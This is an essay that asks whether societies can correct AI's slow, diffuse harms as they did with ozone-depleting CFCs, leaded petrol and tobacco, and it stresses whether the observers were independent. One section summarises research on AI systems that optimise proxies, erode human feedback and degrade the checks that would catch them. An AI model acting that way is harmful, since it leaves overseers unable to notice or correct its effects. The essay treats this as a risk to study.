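# Can societies correct the slow harms of AI as they corrected those of lead and tobacco?

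## The argument, and the ozone layer as its best example

A diffuse harm is damage spread over so many people and years that no single victim or event makes its cause clear. Leaded petrol, cigarettes and the gases that thinned the ozone layer all did this kind of damage, and societies eventually noticed it and took measures that reduced it. People now ask whether artificial intelligence (AI) does diffuse harm too, for example to its users' mental health or to the accuracy of the news they read. The earlier corrections suggest that societies will probably correct these harms as well. The argument against this is that the people and instruments that exposed each earlier harm did not depend on the technology causing it. That may not be true of AI, because it carries, writes and interprets a growing share of what people learn about the world.

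Correction here means the whole process of noticing a harm, publicly accepting that it is real, and taking measures that reduce it. Diffuse harms slow every stage, and not only because they are hard to see. In *Late lessons from early warnings* (2001), the European Environment Agency pointed out that the costs of prevention are usually tangible, immediate and clearly allocated, while the costs of doing nothing are vaguer, later and harder to assign. For example, a chemical company knows roughly what a ban will cost it next year, but nobody can tell which skin cancers in 2010 were caused by spray cans used in 1975.

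When a society makes up for this imbalance, it does so through observers, which are the instruments, scientists and press through which it learns of a harm. An observer is independent to the extent that its funding, data, tools and means of publication come from somewhere other than the harmful technology and its makers. A technology mediates information when it selects, writes, summarises or interprets what people learn about the world. Search engines and television do this, unlike spray cans.

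With these terms the argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A society cannot correct a diffuse harm until observers have brought it to notice, since the victims cannot trace it themselves.
2. In the corrections of the past, those observers were independent of the technology that did the harm.
3. AI is becoming part of the observers, through its mediation of information and its use in research.
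4. The record of past corrections is therefore weak evidence that societies will correct the diffuse harms of AI.

The conclusion is about evidence, so someone can accept it and still have other reasons to expect societies to correct AI's harms. If the second premise is true, the record shows how often societies correct harms when observers are independent. For AI, we need to know how often they do so when observers are only partly independent, and the record can help with that only if it also includes cases where observers weren't independent. The reasoning also has a gap, because past observers may have succeeded for reasons other than their independence.

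One opposing view is that societies have corrected harms before, even when the industries and states responsible controlled much of the evidence against them. Another is that AI will help societies correct harms by giving observers better instruments and far more labour than they have ever had.

An observer's independence can fail in three ways. First, the maker of the technology may pay the observer, as tobacco companies paid for research on smoking. A scientist paid this way can still measure correctly, so the damage often comes from the maker's influence over which questions get funded and which results get publicized. Other funders can repair this damage.

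The technology may also contaminate the measuring instrument, even if everyone involved is honest. A laboratory that measures traces of lead will get misleading results if lead from car exhaust has settled on its benches, and so will a survey of public opinion if respondents paste in a chatbot's answers. Contamination is hard to catch because observers who share a source, a tool or a model can all make the same mistake, and these correlated errors look like agreement.

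Finally, the technology may control the channel to the public. In that case, the observers know about the harm but most other people do not. A social network that ranks posts about the dangers of social networks is in this position. A single company that trains general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, could in principle occupy all three positions at once. It could fund a study, supply the software that analyses the data, and run the assistant that tells the public what the study found.

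### Who has made the argument

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, worked out one part of the argument in 2019. He distinguished goals that people can measure over short periods from goals that they cannot. Someone who wants Bob to vote for Alice can try many ways of persuading him and keep the ones that work. Helping Bob decide whether Alice would bring about the kind of society he wants is harder, because no quick measurement shows whether the help succeeded. Machine learning improves by trial and error against a measure, so Christiano expected it to widen the gap between how well people can achieve the two kinds of goal. He expected societies to steer by proxies, numbers that stand in for what people care about, and thought that pushing to improve those numbers would make them less accurate guides.

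Christiano granted that for a while people would notice this, fix the proxies and restrict the worst abuses. But he worried that as the whole system grew more complex, making these fixes would become too hard for human reasoning and would be left to the same trial and error that caused the trouble. He thought there might be no moment at which everyone agrees that things have gone wrong, partly because the appearance of prosperity is itself one of the measured goals. He was describing what happens if people fail to build AI that tries to do what its makers intend. In the discussion that followed, he said his median expectation was that they would manage it well enough to avoid catastrophe.

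Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that economies, cultures and states serve human interests tolerably well in part because people vote and choose what to buy, and in part because none of these systems could run without human labour and thought. Harmful ideas, for instance, have needed people to hold and spread them, and communities that adopted very destructive ones tended to fail in competition with others. AI is the first technology that could replace human thinking in every role it plays in culture, and a culture that runs through AI could lose much of this feedback. They answer "not necessarily" to the objection that people would notice and coordinate. Companies that gain from replacing people have reason to spend their growing wealth on shaping policy and public opinion, so the institutions that might resist also come under pressure.

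Kulveit and colleagues add that societies build up cultural "antibodies", a shared wariness of new dangers. Over the past few decades, societies have slowly and painfully developed some against spam, online radicalisation and social media addiction. AI brings subtler forms of the same dangers, such as convincing deepfakes and charming artificial companions, and it may also make new ones appear faster. This problem would remain even if every observer were independent of AI, because an observer who needs fifteen years to identify a harm is of little use if the harm changes every two years.

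More recently, Kasneci and Kasneci (2026) came close to making the general argument in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*. They write that the most neglected failures of AI systems "degrade correction", meaning that these failures weaken the human and institutional checks that would have caught them. They present this as a perspective and do not estimate how common such failures are. Christiano, like Kulveit and colleagues, also reasons about mechanisms and does not compare historical corrections to see whether independence made the difference. The ozone layer is a good place to begin that comparison because it fits the argument better than any other well-known case.

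### The prediction of 1974 and the industry's reply

A thin layer of ozone, a form of oxygen, absorbs much of the ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer and damages crops. This layer is in the stratosphere, high in the atmosphere. Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are gases that were used in spray cans and refrigerators. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and F. Sherwood Rowland argued in *Nature* that CFCs would drift up to the stratosphere and destroy ozone there. Nobody had yet measured any loss, but the two chemists took their theory to the press. They warned that a 10 per cent loss could cause as many as 80,000 more skin cancers a year in the United States (quoted in Andersen, Sherman and colleagues, 2018, *The global search and commercialization of alternatives and substitutes for ozone-depleting substances*).

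The manufacturers already had a research programme. In 1972 DuPont invited other producers to discuss where the gases went, when the world was releasing nearly a billion pounds of them a year. Nineteen companies then formed a panel, which eventually spent at least $20 million on research at universities and government laboratories, according to Andersen and colleagues. *The CFC Ban and DuPont's Regulatory Strategy* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997) also describes DuPont starting a programme of research by academics. The manufacturers therefore paid some of the observers, starting before the prediction. Andersen and colleagues, who include a former official of the US Environmental Protection Agency, regard the money as a useful supplement to public funds.

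The industry was rougher in public. In a full-page advertisement in 1975, quoted in EIA's *The man who helped alert the world to a looming disaster*, DuPont warned, "Before a valuable industry is hypothesized out of existence, more facts are needed." DuPont also promised to stop production if evidence showed that its products were harming people by depleting the ozone layer. That same year, according to a Greenpeace campaign paper, *Du Pont*, the company's chairman told a trade magazine that the theory was "a science fiction tale". Another trade publication, *Aerosol Age*, suggested that Molina and Rowland were Soviet agents. Two of Rowland's colleagues later recalled that no chemistry department invited him to lecture for ten years.

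None of this stopped the first measures. Some American companies switched to other propellants and advertised the fact, and in 1978 US regulators banned CFCs from non-essential aerosol products. Canada, Sweden and the Netherlands also passed bans. According to DuPont, world production of CFCs fell and stayed below its 1974 peak through 1983. Governments began to act on a prediction from chemistry years before anyone had shown that ozone had been lost.

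After that the industry's case rested on the lack of any measured ozone loss. In 1981 the manufacturers' trade association, the Chemical Manufacturers Association, sent a paper called *The Chlorofluorocarbon Ozone Theory* to a United Nations committee. It reported the work of three groups of statisticians who had looked for a trend in the world's ground measurements of ozone from 1970 to 1979. The University of Wisconsin found a change of +0.8 per cent, give or take 1.35. Princeton found +1.7, give or take 2.0, and DuPont +1.0, give or take 1.2. The association described these as slight increases, although all three ranges include zero. It also described all three groups as "independent", although DuPont made chlorofluorocarbons. It argued that the method could detect a global change of 1 to 2 per cent in a decade, so regulators could safely wait until a significant decline appeared or the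 theory was secure.

DuPont's figure lies between those of the two universities, so there is little sign that the company's ownership of one group distorted the arithmetic. The weakness was the choice to measure a global trend over a whole decade, which is a poor way to find a deep loss that occurs over one continent for a few weeks each spring. The university and company statisticians overlooked the possibility of such a loss, as did most atmospheric modellers. With hindsight, the Antarctic loss starts to show in the data from around 1976, according to *Measured Ozone Depletion*, a page from the University at Albany.

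### The instrument at Halley Bay

The British Antarctic Survey, a public research institute, had kept an ozone record at its Halley Bay station since the mid-1950s, using a Dobson spectrophotometer. The Survey dates the design to the 1920s in *Twenty years since the discovery of the Ozone Hole*. The instrument measures the ultraviolet light that reaches the ground, which observers use to calculate how much ozone lies overhead. Scientists give the result in Dobson units, each equal to a layer of pure ozone a hundredth of a millimetre thick at standard temperature and pressure. According to NOAA, the US atmospheric agency, the first springtime measurements in Antarctica were around 300 units, or three millimetres.

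Jonathan Shanklin joined the Survey in 1977, aged 24, and inherited a backlog of readings on sheets of paper. *The story behind the discovery of the ozone hole*, from UKRI, the British public research funder, describes how he prepared a display for an open day. Newspapers were reporting concerns about spray cans and the exhaust of Concorde, the supersonic airliner, and Shanklin wanted to reassure visitors by showing that year's ozone values next to those from a decade earlier. He expected them to match, but they differed, and as he worked through the backlog he found that the difference was systematic. In October 1983 the values at Halley station fell below 200 units for the first time. By 1984 the springtime ozone layer there was about two-thirds as thick as in earlier decades.

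Shanklin published the finding in *Nature* in May 1985 with his superior Joe Farman and their colleague Brian Gardiner, under the title *Large losses of total ozone in Antarctica reveal seasonal ClOx/NOx interaction*. They noted that standard models, which calculated conditions at 30 degrees north, had predicted only small changes for at least another decade, and that people accepted those results by default for the whole globe. The three had to show that the models were at fault and not their own equipment. Halley had changed instruments in January 1982, but both the old and the new one gave October values far below March values, a difference absent from the readings of 1957 to 1973. Routine checks against standard lamps ruled out a seasonal fault. The largest correction they would allow was 30 units either way, much smaller than the fall in ozone. Since the winds of the lower stratosphere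 had apparently not changed, they proposed a chemical cause, in which extreme cold made the Antarctic air unusually sensitive to the chlorine building up in it.

The age of the record mattered more than any single reading in it. NASA scientists had seen occasional values near 200 units over Antarctica in satellite data from as early as 1970, but could not tell whether they were real. Halley's series began before the damage did, so it gave a clean baseline against which low October readings could be recognized as a trend. No one had kept the series for this purpose, and CFCs could affect it only by changing the ozone that the instrument measured.

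### What NASA's software did

NASA's Nimbus-7 satellite had been measuring ozone over the whole planet since 1978, and a popular story, which is about half true, explains why it did not find the hole first. *The Loss of '84 and the Surprise of '85*, a school text from the Lawrence Hall of Science, gives a typical version. In it, the scientists had so much data that they programmed the computer to ignore readings outside the expected range, so the low values went undetected until they rechecked the data after the British paper appeared. People often tell this story as a warning about trusting automatic filters.

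The software did treat very low values as suspect. It estimated ozone by comparing the satellite's measurements with 21 standard profiles of the atmosphere, which ran from 200 to 650 units. It could not reliably process values far outside that range, so it flagged them. Gavin Schmidt, in *What did NASA know? and when did they know it?* (2017), says the flag applied to anything below 180 units. But the readings stayed on file, and people were looking at the flags. Bhartia and McPeters, both members of NASA's ozone group, say in *The discovery of the Antarctic Ozone Hole* (2018) that the team found the anomaly within hours of processing the October 1983 data and analysed it within days.

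The delay had other causes. Processing ran about nine months behind, so the NASA team first saw the October 1983 data in June 1984. They suspected a failing sensor and looked for a ground measurement to check it against. The one in the international archive came from the American station at the South Pole, and it showed a normal 300 units, about twice the satellite's figure. That reading was wrong because, as the South Pole group later reported, someone had read the wrong channels on the instrument. Halley's data would have resolved the discrepancy, but the British had not sent them to the archive. The NASA team trusted its satellite only after new South Pole measurements arrived in October 1984. In December it submitted a summary for a conference in Prague the following August. The *Nature* paper came out between the submission and the conference.

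In October 1983 Shanklin wrote to a NASA centre in Virginia to ask whether satellites could confirm his values of around 200 units. The centre replied that it had passed the question to a colleague. The satellite instruments belonged to a different NASA centre, in Maryland, and there is no record that the question reached it.

Farman was more critical of NASA in a British Library interview, which a reader quotes beneath Schmidt's article. He said that NASA had been flagging about 70 per cent of its October data over Antarctica and that "no-one was looking". Bhartia and McPeters were defending their own group, so their account alone would not settle the question. The summary they submitted in December 1984 is better evidence because it predates the British publication by five months, and Schmidt obtained a copy.

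Schmidt concludes that the trouble was poor communication between groups who each held a piece of the answer. For the argument about AI, the true story is more useful than the popular one. The satellite's software was built on the assumption that ozone never falls far below 200 units, and the only outside check available happened to be wrong in a way that supported this assumption. Further measurements that did not depend on the software or repeat the mistake settled the question. Japanese scientists at another station, Syowa, had also reported low values in 1984, but few people noticed. Schmidt thinks one of these groups would soon have announced the hole if Farman's had not, which suggests that the number of separate observers mattered more than how good any one of them was.

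### From the paper to the treaty

NASA's map of the hole reached the public on 7 November 1985, when the *New York Times* printed it. Rowland had borrowed the image at a meeting in Salzburg and given it to the newspaper. Scientists still disagreed about the cause. Some thought that upward winds were bringing in air poor in ozone, and others blamed the solar cycle. Measurements from aircraft during 1987 showed that chlorine was the cause, and on 16 September of that year 24 countries and the European Commission signed the Montreal Protocol. Its first controls on CFCs and on halons, a related group of gases, were modest. Later amendments tightened them and ended CFC production worldwide by 2010.

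The discovery's effect on the treaty is less certain than its fame implies. Thirty-four countries had already agreed on a framework convention in Vienna in March 1985, two months before the *Nature* paper. Bhartia and McPeters say the hole arguably did not directly influence the signing in 1987, though they have no doubt that it helped the public and politicians accept what followed. UKRI, which now includes the funder of the British Antarctic Survey, cites a Deloitte estimate that the treaty would have come five to ten years later if the three British scientists had not found the hole when they did. That estimate is hard to reconcile with the NASA summary already prepared for the Prague meeting. It seems more likely that the discovery would have been delayed by months than by years.

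By then leading chemical firms, including DuPont, had gone from opposing an international agreement to supporting one, and they later competed to sell the substitutes (Falkner 2005). The expected extra cost was not ruinous. In 1987 a team of experts working with the US Environmental Protection Agency estimated that the substitutes would cost three to five times as much to make as CFCs, but CFCs sold for under two dollars a kilogram. From 1988 the United Nations also set up standing panels to advise on the treaty. Industry experts could sit on these panels, and governments could not censor the panels' reports.

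Scientists have kept monitoring the atmosphere since then. Shanklin recounts that they noticed CFCs declining more slowly than expected and traced the excess to a source in China, and that the Chinese government then acted on it. The ozone layer will not recover fully until after 2070, because CFCs stay in the air for fifty years or more.

The ozone case mostly avoided the three ways in which independence can fail. CFC makers paid for a good deal of research, and one of the three statistical groups of 1981 was their own, but a public institute kept the record at Halley and a public agency flew the satellite. CFCs could not contaminate a spectrophotometer. As for the channel, CFCs did not affect what people read, and although the industry could buy a page in a newspaper and make a chemist unwelcome at universities, it did not own *Nature* or the *New York Times*.

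Other things helped too, which makes it harder to say how much of the success was due to the observers' independence. Shanklin credits a picture he could show politicians, the availability of alternatives, and the word "cancer". Farman, writing in *Halocarbons and Stratospheric Ozone* after European ministers had agreed in March 1989 to phase the gases out completely, thought the happy ending owed more to "good fortune" than to "good judgement". Independent observers, a vivid image, a feared disease and a few producers with alternatives to sell were all present in this one case, so it cannot show which of them were necessary.

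## Leaded petrol: an industry that held the data

The makers of leaded petrol paid for nearly all the research on lead for about forty years, whereas the makers of CFCs paid for only part of the research on ozone. Most of the lead money went to one man. The United States still got rid of leaded petrol, though it took about sixty years, so a society can correct a diffuse harm even when most of the people studying it are not independent.

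Lead was added to petrol to cure "knock", a fault in the way fuel burned that limited how powerful engines could be. In 1921 engineers at General Motors found that a little tetraethyl lead, a very poisonous compound, stopped the knock. General Motors, with DuPont and Standard Oil of New Jersey as partners, had leaded petrol on sale by February 1923. Needleman (1998) points out in *Clair Patterson and Robert Kehoe* that the brand name was Ethyl and the word "lead" did not appear on the label.

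The public authorities began to depend on the companies for evidence before leaded petrol was sold. Rosner and Markowitz's *A 'Gift of God'?* describes how a chemistry professor warned the US Public Health Service in October 1922 that lead dust would probably hang over busy streets. One official proposed experiments, but the director of the division that would have run them objected that they might take a year and advised the Service to rely on industry data. When the Surgeon General, who heads the Service, asked DuPont about the danger, Thomas Midgley, the engineer who had found the additive, replied that nobody had experimental data but that the average street would probably have too little lead to detect.

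General Motors then paid the US Bureau of Mines, a federal agency, to study the exhaust. The first contract, in September 1923, left the Bureau fairly free to report its conclusions. By June 1924 the company had the right to comment on manuscripts before publication. Two months later the new Ethyl Corporation, which sold the additive, asked for and got the right to approve them as well. The Bureau's staff avoided the word "lead" in their letters to each other, in case a newspaper got hold of one.

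In October 1924, five of the 49 workers at a Standard Oil laboratory in New Jersey that handled the petrol additive tetraethyl lead died, and 35 others suffered tremors, hallucinations and other severe symptoms. New York City, Philadelphia and other places banned leaded petrol. The day after the fifth man died, the Bureau of Mines announced that exhaust fumes posed no danger to the public.

### The conference of 1925 and Kehoe's rule

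Few people believed the Bureau, so in May 1925 the Surgeon General called a conference of companies, unions and scientists. At the conference, Yandell Henderson, a physiologist at Yale, predicted that lead poisoning would develop so gradually that nearly everyone would be using leaded petrol before the public and the government noticed. He described a diffuse harm well, but he had no measurements to support his prediction. Most of the data presented came from the companies or from studies they had paid for.

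Robert Kehoe, a young doctor at the University of Cincinnati, spoke for the industry. General Motors had hired him the year before to investigate deaths at its own plant. He told the conference that if anyone showed leaded petrol to be an actual danger to the public, its distribution would be "discontinued from that moment", but that until then nobody should throw away such a useful product on the basis of opinion. *Clair Patterson and Robert Kehoe's Paradigm of "Show Me the Data"* (Nriagu, 1998) draws on the work of Alan Loeb, who used the term "Kehoe rule" for the principle that lead stays in petrol until someone proves harm.

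Many people in public health found the rule reasonable. The president of the American Public Health Association said nothing in the statistics of large cities would justify a ban. Henderson wanted the opposite rule, requiring makers to prove the product harmless before selling it. That would have been hard on the makers, since no one can prove that a substance never hurts anybody. A society that banned every suspected product would also lose many harmless ones.

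But Kehoe's rule strongly favours whoever holds the data. Sales continue while the question is open, so the seller profits from every year of doubt. With a slow poison, settling the question takes decades of expensive research, and if only the seller pays for that research, it chooses which questions to study. Sales continue if the studies find nothing or are never done. Because the promise to stop was voluntary, the seller also decided what counted as proof. Loeb observed that both outcomes suited Ethyl. If lead turned out to be harmless, the company had been right all along, and if it turned out to be harmful, the public would have carried the damage during the wait for proof. Nriagu thinks the industry designed its research mainly to create uncertainty, as the tobacco industry later did.

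The United States had one good chance to base its regulation of leaded petrol on research the industry hadn't funded. Ethyl suspended sales after the conference, and the Surgeon General appointed a publicly funded committee of university scientists. In seven months they examined 252 men, mostly drivers and garage workers, and found "no good grounds" for a ban. They also warned that years of wider use might cause chronic disease that their study was too short to detect, and they urged Congress to pay for further work, but it never did. Kehoe said that since there was no sign of immediate danger, the studies should go on "at the expense of the industry most concerned". Leaded petrol went back on sale in June 1926.

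The industry built and equipped a laboratory for Kehoe in Cincinnati and paid all of his salary except one dollar a year, which came from the university. He was also Ethyl's medical director. He wrote to the university's president that his laboratory was "the only source of new information on this subject". According to Needleman, industry supplied almost all the money for American research on lead over the next fifty years. DuPont made a similar promise about CFCs in 1975, but the promise gave DuPont less power because the company did not control the instruments that measured ozone.

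### How contaminated measurements made lead look natural

Kehoe's defence of leaded petrol rested on the claim that lead is a natural part of the human body. Patterson, in *Lead Pollution*, an essay from about 1968, recalls that in the 1920s the leading specialists believed that only people exposed to lead at work carried any. Their methods were too crude to detect it in anyone else. With better instruments, Kehoe found lead in ordinary people's food, blood and urine. Other scientists confirmed this, and he became known as the man who had corrected the experts. The lead was there, but he reached the wrong conclusion about its source, in several steps.

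The first step was in the laboratory. Chemists measure the lead in a piece of bone by dissolving the bone in acid. The acid, the vessel and the air in the room all contain some lead too, which adds to the reading. Chemists try to correct for this by running the same procedure without any bone and subtracting the result, called the blank. If they underestimate the blank, every reading comes out too high, and the error is proportionally largest in the samples with the least lead.

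Suppose that an ancient bone contains 1 unit of lead and a modern one 100, and that the laboratory adds 100 units to each without anyone noticing. The readings are 101 and 200, so the modern bone appears to hold about twice as much lead as the ancient one, when it really holds 100 times as much. These numbers are made up, but experts before 1965 similarly believed, in general, that industry had no more than doubled the lead in the environment, according to Tilton (1998), in *Clair Cameron Patterson*.

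Tilton also gives a real case, in which US government fisheries laboratories reported 400 billionths of a gram of lead per gram of fresh tuna and 700 in tuna from cans sealed with lead solder. These figures made canning look like a minor source of lead. In 1980 Dorothy Settle and Clair Patterson, working in a much cleaner laboratory, found 0.3 in fresh tuna and 1,400 in canned. The official figure for fresh tuna had been over a thousand times too high, and canned tuna contained nearly five thousand times as much lead as fresh.

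Kehoe's second error was his choice of comparison groups. His first "unexposed" group were workers at the General Motors plant in Dayton who did not handle tetraethyl lead themselves, but they worked in the same plant and had lead in their blood. When critics objected, he went to a village outside Mexico City and tested the people, their soil, their food and their dishes. He found lead in the villagers and in the lead-glazed pottery they cooked in and ate from, but he dismissed the pottery as unimportant. He took the similar results from the two groups as proof, although both were contaminated.

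Finally, Kehoe called the lead levels he found "normal". Doctors use that word for values near the average, but people also took it to mean "natural" and "harmless". The average level came from centuries of mining and smelting, and from the petrol that Kehoe's employer was selling.

Kehoe made two further arguments that this level was harmless. He said that people were perfectly healthy below a certain concentration of lead in the blood, and that the body must be coping because adults excrete about as much lead as they take in. Patterson objected that Kehoe had measured the lead his volunteers ate but not the lead they breathed. Lead could also damage cells on its way through the body, even if none of it stayed there.

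None of this required dishonesty. Repeating the tests elsewhere would not have exposed the mistake, because most laboratories used reagents and water that contained lead, so their errors were correlated. Surveys can now have the same problem when chatbots supply some of the answers. To notice the contamination, someone needed to know what the result should have been.

### Patterson's clean laboratory

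As a graduate student in Chicago in the late 1940s, Clair Patterson measured lead in zircons as part of work on dating rocks. Zircons are tiny crystals that take in uranium but almost no lead when they form, and the uranium slowly turns into lead at a known rate. His fellow student George Tilton, who later wrote a memoir of Patterson, measured the uranium. They already knew the age of the granite they were studying, so they could calculate how much lead its zircons should contain, but Patterson kept finding more than that.

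He spent years tracing the excess. In a 1995 interview for the California Institute of Technology (Caltech), he said that it came from everything he used, and that the lead in a visitor's hair could contaminate an entire laboratory. Finding the sources was difficult because measuring the lead in a suspect reagent added more lead to it. He eventually built a laboratory with filtered air, purified reagents and staff in gowns and masks. This let him work out from a meteorite in 1953 that the Earth was about 4.5 billion years old, a figure geologists still accept.

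Patterson then turned to the oceans, still as a geologist. In 1962 he and Tsaihwa Chow calculated that people were releasing about eighty times as much lead each year as was settling into sea-floor sediment. The next year he and Mitsunobu Tatsumoto found three to ten times more lead in surface water than in the deep ocean, where the water is much older. Snow from Mount Lassen, a remote mountain in northern California, pointed to petrol as the source. Lead has several isotopes, atoms of slightly different weight, and their proportions vary with the ore the lead came from. Caltech's *Getting the Lead Out* recounts that the proportions in the snow matched those in Los Angeles air and San Diego petrol, and differed from those in prehistoric sediment off the Californian coast.

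In 1965 Patterson published an estimate that modern human bodies held about a hundred times more lead than was natural. Living things readily take up calcium, which they need, but keep out most barium, a similar but poisonous metal, so the amount of barium relative to calcium falls about a hundredfold between rock and the human body. Lead should have fallen in a similar way, but the published figures for people showed hardly any fall. Caltech's *Lead*, a summary from October 1965, adds that the average American's blood contained 0.25 parts per million of lead. Doctors recognised poisoning at 0.5 to 0.8 parts per million.

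The hundredfold rise was then an inference from chemistry, and the same summary suggested that frozen mammoths or old bones might one day allow a direct test. Patterson's group soon found better material in the ice sheets. In Greenland, snow from before the industrial age survives in datable layers. He and his colleagues sawed blocks of it out of tunnel walls, wearing plastic suits washed in acid. Patterson (1997) explains in *Duck Soup and Lead* that the purest water in most laboratories held a thousand times more lead than this snow, so hardly anyone else could have measured it. By 1970 the group had shown that modern Greenland snow contained over a hundred times as much lead as the pre-industrial layers. Later, 1,600-year-old Peruvian skeletons indicated that the lead in human bone had risen 700 to 1,200 times, so the 1965 estimate had been too low.

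These samples gave Patterson a clean baseline because the ice from 1700 and the Peruvians predated leaded petrol, and the deep-sea fish lived out of its reach. But the samples were useful only if the laboratory didn't contaminate them. Patterson's own group had trouble with this. Better blanks, which measure the lead added during handling and analysis, later reduced the group's estimate of the rise in Antarctic snow to about twofold.

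### Kehoe's review and Patterson's money

*Archives of Environmental Health* asked Kehoe to review Patterson's 1965 paper. Kehoe called its conclusions about the natural level of lead "remarkably naive" and Patterson himself "woefully ignorant" of the subject, but advised the editor to publish so that Patterson would "display these faults" in public. Without denying that people had changed the amount of lead in their surroundings, Kehoe argued that the body seemed able to adapt. Patterson answered that a few thousand years is far too short for evolution to produce such an adaptation.

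The oil industry funded Patterson too. His supervisor, Harrison Brown, had persuaded oil companies that studying lead in sediments might help them find oil, and for years they paid generously for the work. They stopped when Patterson traced the lead in the oceans to petrol. He later told Needleman that men from Ethyl had visited him to offer research money in return for favourable results. He replied with a lecture predicting that science would shut their business down. Afterwards he lost his contracts with the American Petroleum Institute and the Public Health Service, and some of Caltech's trustees tried to have him dismissed.

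Most of this account comes from Patterson's own memory, decades later, though he had already written about the Petroleum Institute's cancellation in the essay of about 1968. He kept his post and went on working, with support from enough sources that no single funder could have ended his research. The National Science Foundation, a federal agency that funds basic research, and the federal health agencies gave him money. Colleagues at other universities wrote joint proposals with him, for which he supplied measurements. Army engineers carried his equipment to Greenland.

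### The Senate hearings and the Academy's panel

In June 1966 a Senate subcommittee chaired by Edmund Muskie held hearings on air pollution. The Surgeon General told it that low doses of lead might harm children and pregnant women. Kehoe testified that leaded petrol posed no danger (on 9 June, according to the transcript in the U.S. Senate's *Air Pollution Abatement*, 1966). When Muskie asked whether other doctors agreed, Kehoe admitted that few would be as certain as he was. He added that he had more experience in the field "than anyone else alive".

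Kehoe also said that lead in Cincinnati's air had fallen since the Second World War. Muskie found this odd, given how much traffic had grown, and Kehoe credited cleaner coal. He did not mention that his laboratory had taken more of its early samples near industrial sites, which may by itself explain the fall. Patterson testified six days later. He pointed out that figures on the back of the page Kehoe had quoted from showed lead in Cincinnati's air rising. Those figures came from the National Air Sampling Network, a separate organisation from Kehoe's.

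Patterson also used the hearings to criticise the health agencies. In 1965 the Public Health Service and California's health department had issued a joint study with the lead industry, which found little to worry about. Patterson told Muskie that agencies should not investigate a hazard together with the companies that cause it. He had also written to California's governor, who in July 1966 signed a law ordering the state's health department to set air quality standards. In 1967 the department re-examined the evidence and concluded that leaded petrol was raising the lead in city dwellers' blood. According to Patterson, it used the same data as before. If so, the data had been good enough in 1965, and the problem was the industry's role in interpreting them.

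Kehoe's influence on scientists faded after this, but the industry kept some influence. In 1970 the new Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) paid for a study by the National Research Council, an arm of the National Academy of Sciences. According to Needleman, the council's staff chose the panel's members by asking people they knew. They left out Patterson and two other prominent critics, John Goldsmith and Harry Schroeder, and one staff member said Goldsmith and Schroeder might be disruptive. Kehoe and employees of DuPont and Ethyl became consultants. A DuPont scientist who had argued for years that tetraethyl lead was harmless drafted the section on adult health. The panel concluded there was no firm evidence of harm at low levels, and the industry announced that the Academy had cleared lead.

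### Why the lead came out

The panel did not stop the EPA, which announced in December 1973 that it would cut the lead in petrol by 60 to 65 per cent in stages. By then there was a second reason to remove lead, which ruins catalytic converters. Carmakers used these to meet limits on other exhaust gases that followed from the Clean Air Act of 1970, so cars with converters needed unleaded petrol regardless of the evidence about children's health. The Nation reports that General Motors had also sold its share of Ethyl in 1962, so it no longer profited from the additive. The United States banned leaded petrol for cars in 1986. The average lead level in American children's blood fell from 15 micrograms per decilitre in 1978 to 3.6 in the 1990s. The makers of the additive went on selling it in poorer countries, and Venezuela's state oil company sold only leaded petrol until 1999.

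It is hard to say how much of this was Patterson's doing. Without the converter, his evidence might have led to a lower limit on lead, or to another panel. But his evidence gave the EPA more reason to reduce lead in the petrol that older cars were burning. Tilton and Needleman, who both knew and admired him, give him most of the credit.

Either way, the case counts against the argument's second premise, that past observers were independent of the technology that did the harm. Most observers of lead were not. The case does fit a weaker premise, that at least one observer had to be independent enough to get a clean measurement and make it public. Patterson took oil money and had Kehoe as a reviewer, but he also had other funders, a laboratory free of the error in everyone else's measurements, and a senator willing to listen. Any worry about AI should therefore be more about whether some observers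 will still be that independent than about whether the average observer is.

The ozone baseline at Halley Bay existed only because the British were taking measurements before the damage began. Nobody measured lead in Greenland in 1700, but Patterson could recover the figure 270 years later because lead had left a physical trace in the ice. That evidence didn't depend on Kehoe's authority, which could affect what doctors called normal.

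The delay caused great harm. Americans burned more than 6 million tons of lead in petrol between 1926 and 1985, by Nriagu's estimate. According to The Nation, about 68 million young children had toxic exposures to lead from petrol.

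## Tobacco: an industry that paid for research and advertising

Cigarette makers never controlled research on smoking as fully as the lead industry controlled research on lead, because doctors, charities and governments were studying smoking before the companies began to pay for science. They had more influence over the press, which earned money from their advertisements. For over forty years the companies used research and advertising to keep the public unsure whether smoking causes disease. Smoking declined anyway, so tobacco is the main counterexample to the claim that societies correct diffuse harms only when observers are independent.

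The harm is diffuse because lung cancer usually appears decades after the first cigarette, and most smokers never get it. Americans smoked about 49 cigarettes per person in 1900, more than 1,300 in 1930 and over 3,000 in 1950, according to *Written Direct*, the medical historian Allan Brandt's testimony for the US government in a lawsuit against tobacco companies. Lung cancer caused almost no deaths in 1900. By 1935 it was killing an estimated 4,000 Americans a year, and by 1945 nearly three times as many. Doctors disagreed about why. Some pointed to X-rays and better diagnosis, some thought people were living long enough to get cancer, and others blamed car exhaust or asphalt roads.

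### The evidence by 1953

In the 1930s several surgeons noticed that nearly all their lung cancer patients smoked. This proved little, since the patients might have had something else in common. In 1948 two teams began case-control studies, which compared lung cancer patients with similar people who did not have the disease. In the United States, a medical student, Ernst Wynder, worked with Evarts Graham, a surgeon who smoked heavily and doubted that smoking caused the disease. They collected the smoking histories of 684 patients. In Britain, Richard Doll and Austin Bradford Hill studied about 650 for the Medical Research Council, a public body. Both teams published in 1950 and concluded that smoking was an important factor in the disease.

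Case-control studies can mislead because people who are already ill may exaggerate their past habits, and interviewers who expect a link may encourage them. Doll and Bradford Hill dealt with the second problem by not telling their interviewers who had cancer. In 1952 they reported the same result from nearly 1,500 cases. The next year Wynder and Graham painted tar from cigarette smoke on the backs of mice, and more than half of the mice developed tumours. Joseph Garland, editor of the *New England Journal of Medicine*, wrote in September 1953 that the association was strong enough to count as "proof within the everyday meaning of the word".

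*Time* and *Reader's Digest* reported the findings, and cigarette sales and tobacco shares fell. Inside the industry, Claude Teague, a chemist at the cigarette maker R. J. Reynolds, reviewed the literature for the company in February 1953 and wrote that the clinical studies tended to confirm the link between heavy smoking and lung cancer.

### Hill & Knowlton's advice

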